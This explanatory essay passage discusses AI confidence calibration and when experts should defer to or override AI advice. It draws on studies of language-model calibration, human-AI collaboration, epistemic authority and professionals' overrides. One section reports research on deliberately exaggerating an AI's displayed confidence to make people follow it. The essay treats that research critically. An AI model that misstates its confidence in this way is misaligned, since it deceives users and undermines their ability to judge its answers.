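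The AI that states 99% or 90% has a far worse calibration error than the one that always states 90%, but it is more useful. If the record shows that it is right 95% of the time when it states 99% and 70% of the time when it states 90%, a user can substitute those rates and get the same information a perfectly calibrated version would give. No correction can make an AI that gives every case the same figure show which answers are more likely to be right. A vendor who quotes only a calibration error therefore leaves out how well the stated confidence separates right answers from wrong ones.

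Developers can correct the figures before users see them. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), a survey, lists histogram binning as one of the standard methods. It groups answers by stated confidence and replaces each stated confidence with the share of right answers in its group. A radiologist could do the same by hand but would need many cases. The first 100 scans include only 20 at the lower confidence, and 14 right out of 20 is compatible with a true accuracy from 48% to 85%.

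### How well calibrated language models are

When researchers ask language models how confident they are, the models usually overstate it, especially on hard questions. In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) tested 11 models released in 2025 or earlier on six sets of questions. On average, the models stated 88% confidence and were right 79% of the time. They were overconfident on logic problems from a law school admission test, of which they solved 58.6%. On easier questions about science and reading comprehension, nearly all the models were underconfident.

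To vary the difficulty without changing the type of question, the researchers asked the models to guess the age at which someone would die, given the person's sex and an age they had already reached. The models also stated the probability that their guess was within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth, which the researchers compared with the correct probability from US life tables. For the one-year margin, the models stated 34.2% on average, but the correct figure was 9.6%. For the 20-year margin, they stated 80.5%, but the correct figure was 92.0%. Their confidence rose as the margin widened, but by too little. People show the same pattern, and any noisy estimate of one's own accuracy will produce some of it. Reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, had an average calibration error of 0.037 on this task, compared with 0.150 for the other models.

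ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, found wide differences among 15 models, the newest of them from early 2026. Their 200 unpublished questions had four options each, and some were unanswerable without information the models lacked, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a particular day. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had the best Brier scores, both 0.103. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite had the worst, 0.367.

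Five of the 15 models scored worse than 0.1875, the expected result of guessing at random and stating 25% each time. That alone doesn't show they were miscalibrated, because a model that was right 70% of the time and always stated 70% would be perfectly calibrated and would score 0.21. But Flash-Lite scored above 0.25, which no calibrated model can do, so it must have been miscalibrated. It was one of the newest Google models in the test, so users can't assume that a recent model is well calibrated.

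A model generates its stated confidence as text, the same way it generates the rest of its answer. It also computes a probability for every token it could produce next, and on a true-or-false question the probability of "true" can serve as an internal confidence. Michael and colleagues compared the two in three older models and found that they were similarly calibrated, though the stated figures were slightly better. However, token probabilities are hard to interpret once a model has reasoned in writing. If the reasoning ends with "the answer should be C", the model is almost certain to produce C next, however weak the reasoning was.

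Other work suggests that models contain information about their own accuracy that their stated confidence doesn't reflect. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that small models state near-maximum confidence on more than 90% of their answers, whether right or wrong, while their token probabilities distinguish right answers from wrong ones much better. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a signal in models' internal activity that tracks accuracy well but is almost unrelated to the confidence they state. Steering the stated figures to match this signal substantially reduced calibration error. This is encouraging for developers but doesn't help a doctor using a chat product, who can't see the signal.

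Unless they ask for a number, most users can judge an AI's confidence only from its wording. This is a poor guide because wrong answers can be as fluent as right ones and models seldom hedge. Michael and colleagues found phrases such as "maybe" or "I'm not sure" in 54 of roughly 80,000 answers, although their instructions discouraged verbal hedging by asking for numbers. They suggest that training on human ratings may increase overconfidence if raters prefer confident answers.

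Readers may then assume the AI is more accurate than it states. *Learning to Trust* (Li and Steyvers, 2026) estimated how accurate 200 people expected an AI to be at different levels of stated confidence, before they had any experience with it. When the AI stated 50%, they expected it to be right about 65% of the time. On the hardest life-expectancy questions, the models had a 9.6% chance of being right but stated 34.2%, which the average participant in Li and Steyvers's experiment would have taken to mean about 54%. This combines two unrelated experiments, and people's starting beliefs varied widely, so the 54% is only an illustration.

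### Learning to correct the figures

People can learn to correct for an AI's miscalibrated confidence if they get feedback. In each of 50 trials in Li and Steyvers's experiment, participants watched coloured dots for one second, then saw the AI's answer about which colour had more dots and its confidence in that answer. They judged whether the AI was right and immediately learned whether their judgement was correct. The two colours had equal numbers of dots, so the AI's confidence was the only useful clue. The AI was right half the time in every group, but the researchers had distorted its confidence in three of the four groups.

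| AI's confidence | Correct judgements, first 10 trials | Correct judgements, last 10 trials |
|---|---|---|
| Not distorted | 62% | 86% |
| Too high | 55% | 87% |
| Too low | 62% | 88% |
| Reversed | 42% | 69% |

With the overconfident AI, the best strategy was to believe it only when it stated more than 75% confidence, and most participants came close to that within 50 trials. The reversed AI was right more often when it stated low confidence, and 44% of the participants who faced it never learned to use it, compared with fewer than 15% in the other groups.

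Conditions were unusually favourable. The AI's stated confidence separated right answers from wrong ones so well that perfect use of it would have given 97% correct judgements, far more than most real systems allow. Participants also got immediate feedback and had no judgement of their own to defend. A radiologist may wait weeks for an outcome, and without feedback the students in the experiments by Jones and colleagues couldn't tell a reliable model from one that was always wrong. The radiologist would do better to record how often the software is right at each level of confidence than to rely on a feel for it.

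### When people don't follow a confident AI

Even a well-calibrated confidence does little good if people give it too little weight. In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (2025, revised August 2026), Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky studied this with about 3,500 Americans who judged whether statements drawn from Wikipedia were true. Participants could search the web and earned money for accuracy. GPT-4o, without web access, supplied a probability that each statement was true. The researchers took this probability from the model's token probabilities and recalibrated it by binning.

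In the first stage, 1,501 participants saw this figure for every statement. They were right 73.5% of the time, almost the same as the AI alone at 73.3%. When the AI put the probability at 50%, participants were right 62% of the time, so their own judgment helped. But when it put the probability below 33% or above 69%, they would have done better by following it.

The second stage tested five ways of dividing the work with 2,000 new participants. The table adds the AI alone for comparison.

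| Who decides | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| People, without the AI's figure | 68.9% |
| People, with the AI's figure | 72.3% |
| People, with a simplified figure (one of three values) | 72.5% |
| The AI alone | 73.3% |
| The AI when confident, otherwise people without its figure | 74.7% |
| The AI when confident, otherwise people with its figure | 74.9% |

The best policy let the AI decide the confident cases and left the other 45.5% to people. Showing people the AI's figure on the cases left to them made no significant difference, because the AI adds little when it is uncertain. Individual users can apply the same policy by choosing a confidence cut-off in advance and accepting the AI's answer when its confidence is higher. The researchers' cut-offs correspond to about 68% confidence, close to the participants' unaided accuracy. The invented expert would need a cut-off of 80%.

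Participants could have responded too little to the AI because they underrated it or because they overrated their own reading of the evidence. To separate the two, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky estimated how participants combined the evidence and compared this with the statistically correct way. Combining it correctly would have raised accuracy by 2.2 percentage points. Correcting only their overconfidence in their own reading would have raised it by 1.7 points, and correcting only their neglect of the AI would have raised it by 0.1. Participants' answers also point to overconfidence, since 29% of the statements they called definitely false were true.

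The radiologists in the earlier chest X-ray study made the opposite mistake, weighting their own view about correctly but giving the AI only about a quarter of the weight it deserved. In the same model, where both weights should be 1, the fact-checkers' weights were 1.6 for their own view and 0.8 for the AI. Either mistake can lead an expert to wrongly override the AI. In the earlier example of an expert who is 80% sure there is no bleed, the AI's flag should raise the probability of a bleed to 69%. It rises to only about a third with the radiologists' weights and 39% with the fact-checkers' weights.

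The remedies differ, however. More evidence of the AI's accuracy might help someone like the radiologists, whereas the fact-checkers mainly needed to see how often they were wrong when they felt sure. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky suggest that professionals may know their own abilities but distrust outside advice, while amateurs do the reverse. Two studies with such different tasks can't establish that, and the breakdown for the fact-checkers comes from a statistical model that the researchers hadn't planned in advance. Users can check their own record to see which mistake they make.

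Confident advice also made people work less. They spent about 40% less time on a statement when the AI expressed certainty than when it gave a probability of 50%, but this did little harm to the quality of their own evidence.

The August revision also estimates results for a much better AI, GPT-5.6 Sol with web search, which classified 86.4% of the statements correctly. The best policy would still leave 13.9% of cases to people, but they would raise accuracy by only about 0.4 points. If people made every decision after seeing the AI's figure, accuracy would be 83.0%, lower than for the AI alone. These predictions are based on how people responded to GPT-4o, and people might give more weight to a visibly better model. Flaws in the reference answers also limit what the figures can show. When the researchers checked 20 of Sol's apparent errors, they found a wrong or ambiguous reference answer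 in 12.

The comparison also showed that accuracy can depend on how the confidence is obtained. GPT-4o classified 73.3% of statements correctly by its token probabilities, but only 67.5% when the researchers asked it to state a probability. Calling every statement true would have been correct about 66% of the time.

### Misstating the confidence on purpose

If people respond too little to an accurate confidence, a designer might exaggerate it. *Uncalibrated Models Can Improve Human-AI Collaboration* (Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou, 2022) tested this on tasks such as dating paintings and recognising American cities from photographs. Participants answered, saw the advice and could then revise their answer. The advice was really the average answer of earlier participants and was roughly calibrated. The researchers fitted a model of how people use advice to several thousand of these decisions,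 then used it to choose how much to raise the displayed confidence.

New participants who saw the exaggerated version finished with more accurate answers. In a follow-up with British participants, the advantage was 8.5 percentage points for paintings, where the advice was 90% accurate, and 1.7 points for cities, where it was 87% accurate. The overall improvement is unlikely to be chance (p = 0.009), but the conditions suited exaggeration because the advice was generally more accurate than the participants, none of whom were experts or received feedback on individual questions. Vodrahalli and colleagues acknowledge that the method can mislead users and say it isn't ready for practical use.

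Later work gives reasons to expect the benefit to fade. Li and Steyvers's participants learned to discount an overconfident AI within 50 trials. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky calculated that the best exaggeration in their fact-checking task would display 100% whenever the true probability was at least 75%, and 0% whenever it was 32% or less. People who took these figures at face value would be right 74.7% of the time. Once they had learned what the figures meant, their accuracy would fall to 73.3%, slightly below the 73.5% they would achieve with the true figures. Exaggeration loses information, because it displays 100% both for a statement with a 76% chance of being true and for one with a 99% chance. The researchers estimated these effects without testing them on people.

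An exaggerated display may also change people's confidence in their own answers, which *As Confidence Aligns* (2025) reports drifts towards the confidence the AI displays. Where this drift made people's calibration worse, it was mostly because they had become more overconfident. They then relied more on their own decisions, which is the opposite of what the exaggeration is meant to achieve.

Understating the AI's confidence may be better for teaching. *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026) describes an experiment in which 300 novices judged how likely it was that images of white blood cells showed a type associated with cancer. They practised with an AI that was 94% accurate and were then tested without it. One group saw the AI's original probabilities, which were too cautious for its accuracy. Another saw well-calibrated probabilities, and a third saw only its yes-or-no answers.

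Only the group with the overcautious display became better calibrated. The miscalibration component of their Brier score fell from 0.063 to 0.041, while the other groups' scores on this component barely changed. Accuracy rose by about three percentage points in all three groups, with no clear difference between them, so people seem mainly to have learned from the cautious display to make fewer extreme judgements. That lesson is useful for anyone who, like the fact-checkers, overrates their own reading. The experiment didn't test whether these novices then used an AI's advice better, and a display that suits a training course could still lead to worse decisions in a clinic.

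A designer can also adapt the confidence to the user while keeping it accurate. Suppose the software gives a 70% probability of a bleed for each scan in a set, and 70% of the scans do show one. The share might be 60% among scans where the radiologist leans towards a bleed and 80% among those where the radiologist leans against. The 70% figure is calibrated, but it will mislead a radiologist who naturally raises it when leaning towards a bleed and lowers it when leaning against. If the radiologist enters a first judgement, the software can display 60% or 80% instead.

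Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez (2025), in *Human-Alignment Influences the Utility of AI-assisted Decision Making*, tested this idea with 703 people and a card game. Participants saw 21 cards from a pile of 65, guessed whether a card drawn from the pile would be red or black, and could revise the guess after seeing the AI's probability. The AI was equally well calibrated in the first three groups, but in one of them the researchers chose the visible cards to give misleading impressions among piles with the same AI probability. Participants in this group who first guessed the less likely colour switched to the more likely one less often than those in the other two, by at least 15 percentage points. In a fourth group, adjusting the AI's probabilities to participants' own confidence narrowed this gap by about two points.

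## Deciding whether a hunch justifies overriding the AI

A radiologist can know both error rates, do the arithmetic and still feel that the AI is wrong about a particular scan. Philosophers have long argued about the more general question of whether people's own reasons still count once someone more reliable has given an answer.

### Do one's own reasons still count?

Zagzebski (2014) argues in *Epistemic Authority and Its Critics* that an authority's belief replaces a person's other reasons for or against a claim, rather than being added to them. This view, known as the pre-emption thesis, applies when the person conscientiously judges that believing the authority is more likely to lead to the truth than working out the answer alone.

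The main argument for this view comes from the philosopher Joseph Raz. Lackey (2018) calls it the track record argument in *Experts and Peer Disagreement*. It concerns someone who first makes up their own mind, then gives extra weight to the authority's answer because the authority is right more often. When the extra weight changes their answer, they are wrong only as often as the authority, but when they still disagree, they are wrong as often as before, which is more often than the authority. They would therefore do better to accept every answer the authority gives.

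If the invented expert overrides the AI in 11 of their 26 disagreements, with no way of telling where it is wrong, they can expect to be right in only three or four of the 11. They would get about 86 of 100 answers right, compared with 90 if they copied the AI every time.

Zagzebski also draws on experiments in which people and rats predict whether a green or a red light will flash. If green flashes 75% of the time, rats always choose green and are right 75% of the time. People choose green on about 75% of the trials, which makes them right only 62.5% of the time (0.75² + 0.25²). An expert would make the same mistake by overriding the AI in 31% of disagreements because it is wrong in 31% of them. With eight overrides picked at random, the expert would be right in about 15 of the 26 disagreements, instead of 18 by always following the AI.

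Lackey defends the opposing total-evidence view, on which an expert's word is one piece of evidence to weigh with the rest. She points out that someone who weighs the evidence can get the same results as someone who defers, by giving the authority's answer so much weight that it always outweighs the other evidence. She also suggests policies that should do better than constant deference, such as following the authority except when one is certain, or knows, that it is wrong.

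The first of these exceptions, for people who know that the AI is wrong, is risky because knowing this feels much the same as merely being sure of it. In *Epistemic Authorities, Preemption and Predatory Behavior*, Hexsel repeats the philosopher Thomas Grundmann's objection that feeling certain an authority is wrong doesn't make a layperson more likely than the authority to be right. The experiments by Jones and colleagues support this, since the students in them were often wrong when they felt almost certain.

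Lackey's objection about absurd answers is harder to dismiss. Zagzebski considers a doctor who tells a patient to take 4,000 pills an hour, and replies that the patient can stop regarding the doctor as an authority. But the patient can only recognise the instruction as absurd by comparing it with other things they know, which pre-emption was supposed to rule out. However, Grundmann notes in *Preemptive Authority* that some expert judgements that seem outrageous are true. A radiologist who finds a flag absurd has good reason to check whether the software read the right patient's scan, but not yet to dismiss the flag.

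The two sides disagree less in practice than they seem to. Raz assumed that the person has no other relevant information. Hexsel defends a version of pre-emption, developed by Constantin and Grundmann, that lets a person use any evidence they have reason to believe the authority ignored. Both sides can therefore agree that the radiologist may use a fact the AI never had, but they still disagree about evidence that the radiologist and the AI both had.

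On that question, the total-evidence view fits the earlier calculations better. If the AI's and the expert's errors are independent, the expert's contrary reading of the same scan lowers the probability that the AI is right from 90% to 69%. Someone who adopted the AI's 90% would report the more likely answer but be too confident in it. The difference matters if 69% is low enough to justify another test and 90% is not. Hexsel limits the thesis to laypeople facing experts, so it does not apply to a trained radiologist.

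Jäger (2015), in *Epistemic Authority, Preemptive Reasons, and Understanding*, objects that replacement also causes problems when the person and the authority already agree. The invented pair illustrates one such problem. When the two agree and their errors are independent, their answer is right about 97% of the time, but an expert who disregarded their own reading would stay only 90% confident in it. Jäger would rather have authorities help people see how much their own reasons are worth, which is difficult for software that only displays a flag.

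### A rule for when to defer

Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, turns the total-evidence view into a rule. Users should defer to an AI with an established advantage in its field unless at least one of these conditions holds:

- The question lies outside the domain in which the AI was validated.
- There is evidence that the AI is systematically biased or makes recurring errors.
- A comparably reliable person or AI disagrees.
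- The user has independent reasons that the AI plausibly did not consider.

If one of them holds, the user holds off on deferring to the AI, or reconsiders whether to. That isn't the same as overriding the AI, since a second look may well confirm its answer.

The first two conditions are fairly easy to check against the published tests and the user's own record. The third depends on who counts as comparable. If the AI and the expert are each right 90% of the time, the expert would not defer to the AI when they disagree, which is reasonable because both are equally likely to be right. But an expert who is right 80% of the time and wrongly believes they match the AI would not defer either. A second reader can help with this problem.

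The fourth condition is the easiest to meet, because almost anyone can think of something the AI might not have considered. Lange also warns that people impressed by an AI's record may make the opposite mistake of assuming it has already taken their reasons into account, and so not mention the one fact it lacked.

Lange thinks few current systems meet the standard for deference by default, although narrow medical imaging tools that have passed rigorous clinical validation come close. Some philosophers go further and deny that an AI can be an authority at all. One argument is that medicine looks for causes and AI finds only correlations, so doctors should treat AI as another tool. Another attacks the comparison between AI and human experts. Majszak and Sartori (2026), in *AI, Experts, and Epistemic Authority*, reply to Boisseau's recent version of this argument. They say the comparison was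 meant to show only that AI can be a source of authority and trust, not that it is an expert. They add that something can be both a scientific instrument and an expert.

This argument makes little difference to a decision about one scan. A nurse who feels no fever on a patient's forehead should usually trust a thermometer that shows one, even though nobody thinks a thermometer is an authority. The argument about correlations does matter in practice, because a correlation that holds in one hospital can disappear in another, as it did for the chest X-ray models that Rafferty and Rajan tested, but Lange's first condition already covers that problem.

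### Why a hunch cannot vouch for itself

*Reflection and Disagreement* (Elga, 2007) argues that when two people disagree, each should use the probability they would have given, before thinking the question through, to being right in such a disagreement. For the radiologist in the invented example, that probability is 31%, because they knew before opening the scan that the AI is right in 18 of every 26 disagreements. The radiologist may think this case is different because the scan so clearly shows no bleed, but that conviction doesn't raise the probability, since they also held a contrary view in the 18 disagreements where they were wrong.

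Elga imagines two friends, equally good at judging horse races, who watch a race and disagree about which horse won. Suppose one of them could reasonably be 70% confident of being right just because the race looked that way to them. After many such disagreements, that friend could conclude that they had been right about 70% of the time and must be the better judge, without learning the result of a single race. Elga calls this absurd. The same reasoning would let the invented expert claim to have won 18 of the 26 disagreements, when the AI actually won 18.

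This also limits what counts as a recurring error under Lange's second condition. If a radiologist remembers the software "getting it wrong" on dozens of scans, those cases count only as disagreements unless a later scan or a second reader confirmed that the software was wrong.

The rule allows people to use what they know about the circumstances. If one friend can't think straight in hot weather, the other can be 80% confident of being right when they disagree on a hot day, provided they would have expected this before the disagreement. Similarly, a radiologist who has confirmed that the software often fails on scans taken after surgery can trust it less on those scans. The strength of a conviction can also count, but only as much as the record supports.

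Elga discusses an example from David Christensen in which two friends split a modest restaurant bill. One calculates that each owes $28, and the other calculates $280. Before doing the sum, the first friend would have expected that if the other's answer looked insane, it was probably wrong. So the first friend may stick with $28. But suppose the second friend finds $28 just as insane, and each has been wrong in about half of such disputes. Then the two are again equally likely to be right. A radiologist who finds a flag ridiculous is in a similar position if the software attaches 99% confidence to it and its confidence levels have been accurate.

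On the rival right-reasons view, someone who has judged the evidence correctly may reasonably stick to their conclusion. This has some appeal, since if the scan really shows no bleed, the radiologist would be giving up a sound judgement for a poor one by deferring to the AI. The view may be a fair way to assess the decision afterwards, but it doesn't help the person making it, because a radiologist who had misread the scan would also believe that the evidence was on their side.

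Elga treats information that the adviser lacks separately. A weather forecaster puts the chance of rain at 5%, but doesn't know that someone has been secretly seeding the clouds. The cloud-seeder shouldn't adopt the 5% or ignore the forecaster. They should believe what the forecaster would believe if told about the seeding. In symbols,

P(H | the adviser has P′) = P′(H | X)

where H is the claim, P′ stands for the adviser's probabilities and X is the extra information. The formula is for someone who fully trusts the adviser's judgement and doubts only that the adviser has all the facts.

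With some AI systems, the user can find the right-hand side by experiment. Lange suggests giving the AI the missing reasons and asking for an updated assessment. It is best to add only the fact, not the conclusion the user hopes for, so that any change in the answer comes from the fact.

### The broken leg

Meehl gave roughly this example of a fact that should override a formula. A formula gives a 90% probability that a professor will go to the cinema tonight, but then someone learns that the professor has just broken a leg. This fact should override the formula because the formula was built without any information about broken legs, and people who have just broken one very rarely go to the cinema.

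Few reasons for an override are that good, but the standard they have to meet is easy to calculate. On a yes-or-no question, an expert who overrides the AI n times and is right in a share q of those cases gains nq correct answers and loses n(1 − q), compared with accepting its advice:

change in correct answers = nq − n(1 − q) = n(2q − 1)

If both kinds of mistake are equally bad, overrides improve results only when q, the share of them that are right, is above one half. If one kind is worse, the threshold changes. When there are more than two possible answers, the expert only needs to be right more often than the AI on the cases they override, which can be less than half the time.

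In the invented pair, the expert starts at 31%, odds of 8 to 18. To bring the odds above even, a piece of private information must be more than 2.25 times as probable if the expert is right as it is if the AI is right. The better the AI, the stronger the information has to be:

| AI's accuracy | Chance that an 80% expert is right in a disagreement | Likelihood ratio the private information must exceed |
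|---|---|---|
| 80% | 50% | 1 |
| 90% | 31% | 2.25 |
| 95% | 17% | 4.75 |
| 99% | 4% | 24.75 |

A broken leg would probably justify overriding the AI in every row of the table. A fact with a likelihood ratio of 3 would justify overriding the AI that is right 90% of the time, but not the one that is right 95% of the time. So as the software becomes more accurate, a reason that used to justify overriding it may no longer be enough.

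These figures average over both kinds of disagreement. In the invented head-scan example, the base rate of bleeds is enough to justify overriding the AI when only the AI flags a scan, even if the expert has no private information. When only the expert sees a bleed, the expert's private information would need a likelihood ratio of around ten to justify an override.

People easily overlook how often the same special fact appears in cases where the formula is right. *Statistical Prediction versus Clinical Prediction* (Dawes, Faust and Meehl, 1993) describes how the University of Oregon's psychology department began to screen applicants by grades and test scores. Dawes told the admissions committee that it would see only applicants who had passed the screening, but he secretly included any applicant below the cut-off who seemed to have a particular strength that the scores didn't reflect. None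 of these applicants received ratings high enough to have a chance of admission.

The strengths were real, and the formula didn't include them. But for every applicant below the cut-off with such a strength, another above the cut-off had a comparable one, so there was no good reason to prefer the applicant with the lower score. The test is limited because it compared the formula with the committee's ratings, not with how the students would have done. Still, it shows that information missing from the formula can be relevant and favour an applicant without being a reason to override the formula.

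### Telling private information from a feeling

Private information is something relevant that the user knows and the AI was not given. A feeling about the facts they both have can seem just as convincing. A few questions help to separate them:

- Is it a fact that a colleague could check? "The patient fell off a ladder this morning" is one. "That doesn't look like blood to me" is a second opinion on the same image.
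- Did the AI have it? Software that reads only the image has no information about the fall, but a language model that received the referral letter may have. An AI can also have a fact and be unable to use it. If it regularly mistakes surgical clips for blood, then recognising a clip is as good as private information, provided that someone has confirmed those mistakes.
- Did it seem relevant before the AI's answer appeared? Anyone who looks hard enough can find something unusual about a case. A first judgement written down with its reasons answers this question.
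- Is it rarer in cases where the AI is right? If most of the patients who come for a head scan have had a fall, the ladder adds little.
- Has a recent case made it seem more important? A radiologist who missed a bleed last week may see signs of one everywhere, although last week's patient has nothing to do with today's scan.
- Would the AI's answer change if it had the fact? A fact can be new to the AI and still be too weak to matter.

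The answers are worth recording. Suppose the expert records a short reason for each of the 26 disagreements, and in six of them the expert knew something the AI didn't. The expert was right in five of those six, but in only three of the other 20. If the expert overrode the AI only in those six cases, they would get 94 of the 100 cases right, four more than by always copying it.

Six cases are too few to rely on. The expert from the first section overrode the AI 11 times and was right five times. The interval for the true share of correct overrides, calculated as before, is 21% to 72%, so we can't tell whether these overrides help or harm. Someone who was right in 21 of 30 overrides could be fairly confident that they help, because the interval would be 52% to 83%.

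The track record is also the fairest way to judge a hunch that the expert can't explain. Experienced people sometimes notice things they can't put into words, and if their unexplained hunches are right often enough, they should act on them. So far, though, research has found little evidence that they are. Dawes and colleagues describe studies that split experts' judgements into a part that a simple weighted sum of the recorded facts can predict, a random part, and a consistent remainder that presumably reflects intuition. Only the predictable part was related to outcomes. Because these studies used information that researchers could record and code, they count against hunches about facts the expert and the AI share, but not against hunches based on something missing from the AI's data.

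Doctors have sometimes done better than a formula when they had information it lacked. Dawes and colleagues mention a study in which an intensive care specialist who had talked to the patients and examined them predicted outcomes better than a scoring system called APACHE-II. In another study, doctors who saw the patients made better diagnoses than a statistical formula. By the time the chapter appeared, however, a new version of the scoring system, APACHE-III, had predicted survival better than doctors did. A specialist's advantage may last only until the developers add the missing information or otherwise improve the system, so users should check after each update whether the AI now has the facts they used to supply.

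### What happens when professionals override

Dawes and colleagues report that in the few settings where researchers had tested this by 1993, predictions were worse when people could correct an algorithm than when it was used alone. Professionals would improve on the algorithm if they overrode it only when they knew a rare, decisive fact that it didn't take into account. In one study, people chose which of two baseball players had won an award, after learning that the player whose team finished higher had won 70% of the time. Baseball experts did worse than people who knew little about the sport, apparently because they used the rule less often. Both groups would have done better by applying the rule every time.

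The best evidence from real decisions comes from American courts. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) studies bail judges in a large mid-Atlantic city. The judges decide whether to release defendants before trial, and an algorithm gives them a risk score and a recommendation. By law, they are supposed to consider only the risk of misconduct (failing to appear in court or being arrested for a new crime), so it is unusually clear what counts as a mistake.

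A strict judge will see less misconduct than a lenient one simply by releasing fewer people, so the researchers compared each judge with what the algorithm would have achieved by releasing the same share of defendants. At a fixed share, for every defendant a judge releases against the algorithm's ranking, another stays in jail whom the algorithm would have released. Nobody can observe what detained defendants would have done if released, so the researchers extrapolated from differences between lenient and strict judges. They could do this because the court assigns cases to judges more or less at random, which means the defendants whom lenient judges release provide information about those whom strict judges detain.

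On average, the judges' overrides raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15%. Ninety per cent of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and the other 10% did better. Nearly 70% of all the judges made overrides that were no better than random.

The successful judges overrode the AI about as often as the others, and for defendants who looked similar on paper. The two groups had similar experience, political affiliations and demographic backgrounds, but the successful judges were much less likely to have worked in law enforcement. The main difference seems to be how they used private information. To examine this, Angelova and colleagues built algorithms that predicted the judges' decisions from the recorded facts alone. The successful judges outperformed the algorithms that predicted their decisions, which suggests that whatever else they learned about defendants was useful.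 The unsuccessful judges did worse than the algorithms that predicted theirs, so they would have been better off without their private information.

The unsuccessful judges also gave too much weight to facts that predict little, such as an out-of-state address. After a case in which someone on pretrial release had been arrested for a serious violent crime, they detained more low-risk defendants in other cases, and misconduct did not detectably fall. In a survey about how they set money bail, they attached far more importance to demographic factors such as race than the successful judges, who cared more about mental health, substance abuse and whether the defendant could afford to pay.

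The main result held up when the researchers changed the method of extrapolation and the definition of misconduct, but their explanation for it is more tentative. For example, judges reported in the survey what matters to them, which may not be what sways them in court. There is also nothing to suggest that exactly 90% of radiologists would do worse than their software. A more general lesson is that neither years of experience nor the number of overrides identified the judges who were good at overriding. People who want to know whether they override well have to count how their overrides turned out.

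Studies of other professions have reached similar conclusions, with exceptions. Angelova and colleagues cite a 2018 study by Hoffman, Kahn and Li, which found that managers who often overrode an algorithm's hiring recommendations made worse hires. A study of patients with atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, found that differences in how patients respond to treatment did not justify most of the doctors' departures from the guidelines. But doctors and their close relatives follow medication guidelines less often than other patients do. Doctors may know when a guideline doesn't fit, or they may just be more confident about ignoring it.

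### Adjusting a number

When the AI's advice is a number, such as a sales forecast, splitting the difference between it and your own estimate is often a poor compromise. Suppose an algorithm predicts that a shop will sell 100 units of a product next week, and the manager predicts 130 but orders 115. If the manager knows of a promotion that isn't in the algorithm's data and will add 30 sales, 115 is 15 too few. If there is no promotion and the manager just has a good feeling about the product, the algorithm's 100 may be right, and 115 is then 15 too many.

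In *Human-Algorithm Collaboration with Private Information*, Balakrishnan, Ferreira and Tong (2026) asked participants in an online experiment to predict demand for 20 products with the help of an algorithm. Participants tended to give the algorithm's prediction a constant weight, whether or not they had valuable information of their own. They therefore followed it too closely when they knew something important and not closely enough when they didn't, which raised their prediction error by 20% to 61%.

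A constant weight can still beat relying on either forecast alone. Dawes and colleagues cite a 1990 study by Blattberg and Hoch that recommended "50% model and 50% manager" for business forecasts, because managers had information that the models lacked. The shop example shows how both findings can be right. Suppose half the products have an unrecorded promotion, and that the manager predicts 130 for every product:

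| Forecast | Error with a promotion (130 sold) | Error without one (100 sold) | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always the algorithm's 100 | 30 | 0 | 450 |
| Always the manager's 130 | 0 | 30 | 450 |
| Always the average, 115 | 15 | 15 | 225 |
| 130 with a promotion, 100 without | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Averaging halves the squared error because it avoids the large mistakes, but using the private information only where it exists removes the error. Real sales are never this predictable, and a manager's feeling about a product may be useful even without a promotion. In that case a small adjustment would be right, as it is when two people independently estimate the same number. But its size should still depend on what the manager knows about that product.

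Balakrishnan and colleagues tested two ways to help. Showing people which facts the algorithm used, without explaining how it combined them, reduced their prediction error by 25%. Such a list makes it easier to tell whether the AI already had a fact, and a vendor could provide one even for a system whose workings nobody can explain. The second method discouraged people from averaging and told them to use only their private information to decide how far to move from the algorithm's prediction. It reduced the error by 34%.

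A manager following the second method would start from 100 and estimate only how many sales the promotion will add. If similar promotions have usually added 20 sales, the forecast should be 120. The other 10 sales in the manager's forecast of 130 come from a different interpretation of facts the algorithm already had.

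## Arranging the work so that mistakes on both sides are caught

A radiologist who knows when an override is justified may still accept a wrong flag at the end of a long shift, or dismiss a correct one. A department can reduce these mistakes by changing when people see the AI's answer, who settles a disagreement and which cases get a second look. Many of these changes only make people follow the AI more or less often, so the department first needs to know whether its staff follow it too often or too rarely.

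### Too much reliance and too little

*Augmentation or erosion?* describes a 2023 study by Dratsch and colleagues in which wrong suggestions misled even very experienced radiologists. The study had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms on a standard scale of suspicion, with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The suggestions were right for the first ten mammograms, to make the system seem credible, and wrong for 12 of the other 40. Very experienced radiologists chose the correct category 82.3% of the time when the suggestion was right and 45.5% when it was wrong. Inexperienced radiologists did so 79.7% and 19.8% of the time.

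Ten correct suggestions in a row are compatible with a true error rate as high as 26%, so they were weak grounds for so much deference. But the suggestions in the experiment were wrong far more often than those of products in clinical use, and no patient's care depended on the answers. The experiment therefore shows that experts are susceptible to following wrong suggestions, but not how often they do so in a clinic.

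An AI can also mislead people by failing to flag a problem. The same review describes an eye-tracking study of ten British breast-screening readers. On cancers that the AI missed, their median sensitivity was 71% without the AI and 39% with it. The study was small, and it too used an unusually high share of AI errors.

Training does not reliably prevent over-reliance. In a trial published in *NEJM AI*, Qazi and colleagues gave 44 physicians six written cases and optional access to a language model. All 44 had completed a 20-hour course on AI. Physicians whose model gave deliberately wrong advice in three cases scored 73.3%, compared with 84.9% for those whose model had no planted errors. The course may still have helped, but the trial had no untrained group for comparison.

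Other specialists hardly respond to advice. Küper, Lodde and colleagues (2025), in *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems*, used the judge-adviser design and asked 223 dermatologists to rate 24 skin lesions on a scale from definitely benign to definitely malignant. The dermatologists knew that the AI was about 80% accurate, and it was right on 19 of the 24 lesions. They ended up with the correct answer in 139 of the 1,384 cases (10%) where only the AI was right, and kept their answer in 487 of the 569 cases (86%) where only they were right. Their accuracy rose by one percentage point, to 65%, whereas copying the AI would have given them 79%.

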